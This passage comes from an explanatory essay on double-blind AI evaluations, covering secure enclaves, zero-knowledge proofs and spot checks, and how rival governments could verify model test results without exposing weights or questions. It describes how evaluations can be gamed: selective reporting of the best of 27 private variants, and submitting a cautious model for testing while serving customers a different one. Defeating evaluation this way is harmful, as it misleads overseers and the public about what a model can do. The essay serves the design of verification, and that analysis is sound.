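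*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) also calls the model "frontier class", which is a generous description of Flash-Lite, the small, cheap member of a 2025 model family. It ran on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. No trial has yet used a leading model. Google and its partners published no scores, so outsiders can't compare the result with an ordinary test. Their figure of less than 5% extra computing comes from an earlier NVIDIA article.

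The testers also had to trust Google more than the term "double-blind" suggests. AVERI accepted that it could not inspect everything, because rewriting all of Gemini's code in open-source functions would have taken too much work. Google's own services signed and checked the report on the software. An enclave normally protects its users unless the cloud company and the chip maker collude, but here the cloud company was also the model's developer. If the test questions are about nerve agents, an institute should insist on a cloud that belongs to neither side.

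A trillion-parameter model with one terabyte of weights would need at least 13 chips of this size. Trask and colleagues plan to try clusters next, but the 2024 trial's organisers warned that the timing of messages between chips could reveal information about the model.

### Proof without trusting a chip

Cryptography could remove the need to trust a chip maker. In a zero-knowledge proof of a test result, the developer publishes a hash of the weights before running the test, then produces a mathematical proof that the model with that hash gave those answers. The BSI could check the proof without seeing the weights. But the developer normally sees the questions, because it runs the model. Hiding the questions too would require other methods, such as homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it.

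Schnabl and colleagues describe zero-knowledge proofs of a model's answers as "orders of magnitude slower". If the slowdown were a thousandfold, a one-day test would take almost three years.

Spot checks would require fewer proofs. The developer would commit to all its answers, and the evaluator would then choose 30 at random for the developer to prove. If the developer had faked 10% of a large set of answers, the chance of catching at least one fake would be 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. The check would probably miss a developer that had faked only one or two answers, which might be enough to hide a recipe.

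### What a certificate can't guarantee

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, which make the main chips for this, are all American. A Chinese official could reasonably fear that Washington had secret access to them, and an American official would have the same fear about a Chinese chip. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running a test on hardware from several makers, so that anyone forging the result would have to compromise all of it. But this makes leaks more likely, because breaking one enclave is enough to expose the weights and the questions. It therefore suits tests where the two governments doubt each other's honesty but have little to keep secret. The governments could also try to design the hardware together. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union developed ways to verify nuclear agreements in a Joint Verification Experiment.

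An enclave also can't prevent the answers from revealing information about the model. If the institute receives every answer in full, it could use them to train an imitation of the model. Anthropic would find this harder to notice than usual because it couldn't see the questions. Releasing only a score helps, but a tester with unlimited runs could submit one question at a time and learn how the model did on each.

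Developers can exploit repeated runs too. Trask and colleagues cite a leading laboratory that tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published only the best result. If 27 equally good versions each took a 500-question test, with a 60% chance of answering any question correctly, chance alone would lift the best score to about 64%. The two sides should therefore write a limit on the number of runs into the approved code and log every run.

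The hardest problem is proving that the model a developer submits is the one it sells. Anthropic could submit a cautious model to the institute and offer customers a different one, and the certificate would still be genuine. Schnabl and colleagues propose that the developer also serve customers from an enclave. The enclave would start only if the weights matched the hash in the public log, and each answer would come with its own certificate. Microsoft already sells a service that runs models in protected hardware and publishes which versions it has approved, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). But a developer would have to serve all its customers this way and repeat the test after every update.

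An evaluator inside the company could confirm more simply that it submitted the right model, by looking at what its servers are running. Amodei expects embedded evaluators to check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The enclave and the evaluator would work well together, since the enclave protects the questions and the evaluator verifies the model.

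### If these methods worked at full scale

Supporters of wide sharing would have to concede that the public can trust some results without seeing the tests behind them. An institute could publish a score certified by an enclave and keep its nerve agent questions secret. But supporters would still have a good argument for publishing the scoring code. In 2024, the Singapore institute's software misread a model's maths answers, and an enclave would have certified the wrong score.

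If a model can be tested without being handed over, supporters of tiered access would have to let countries they don't fully trust run tests. Kenya could test an American model in Swahili, and the only thing it could leak would be the result. The trusted group could still restrict access to dangerous findings, but it would have less reason to stop Kenya from looking for them.

If enclaves hid elicitation techniques and sensitive questions, a Chinese institute could run a secret test on a closed American model. People who favour narrow cooperation between rivals would then have to reconsider which projects are too risky, because it would be hard to defend limiting cooperation to definitions and procedures.

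David Sacks argues that the United States can't verify anything China promises. If a model could be tested without being handed over, people who want to limit sharing could no longer rely on all of that argument, because American officials could check a Chinese company's test result without trusting the company. They could not check whether the company had a second, more dangerous model that it never submitted, so Sacks would still be right about a promise to stop building such models.
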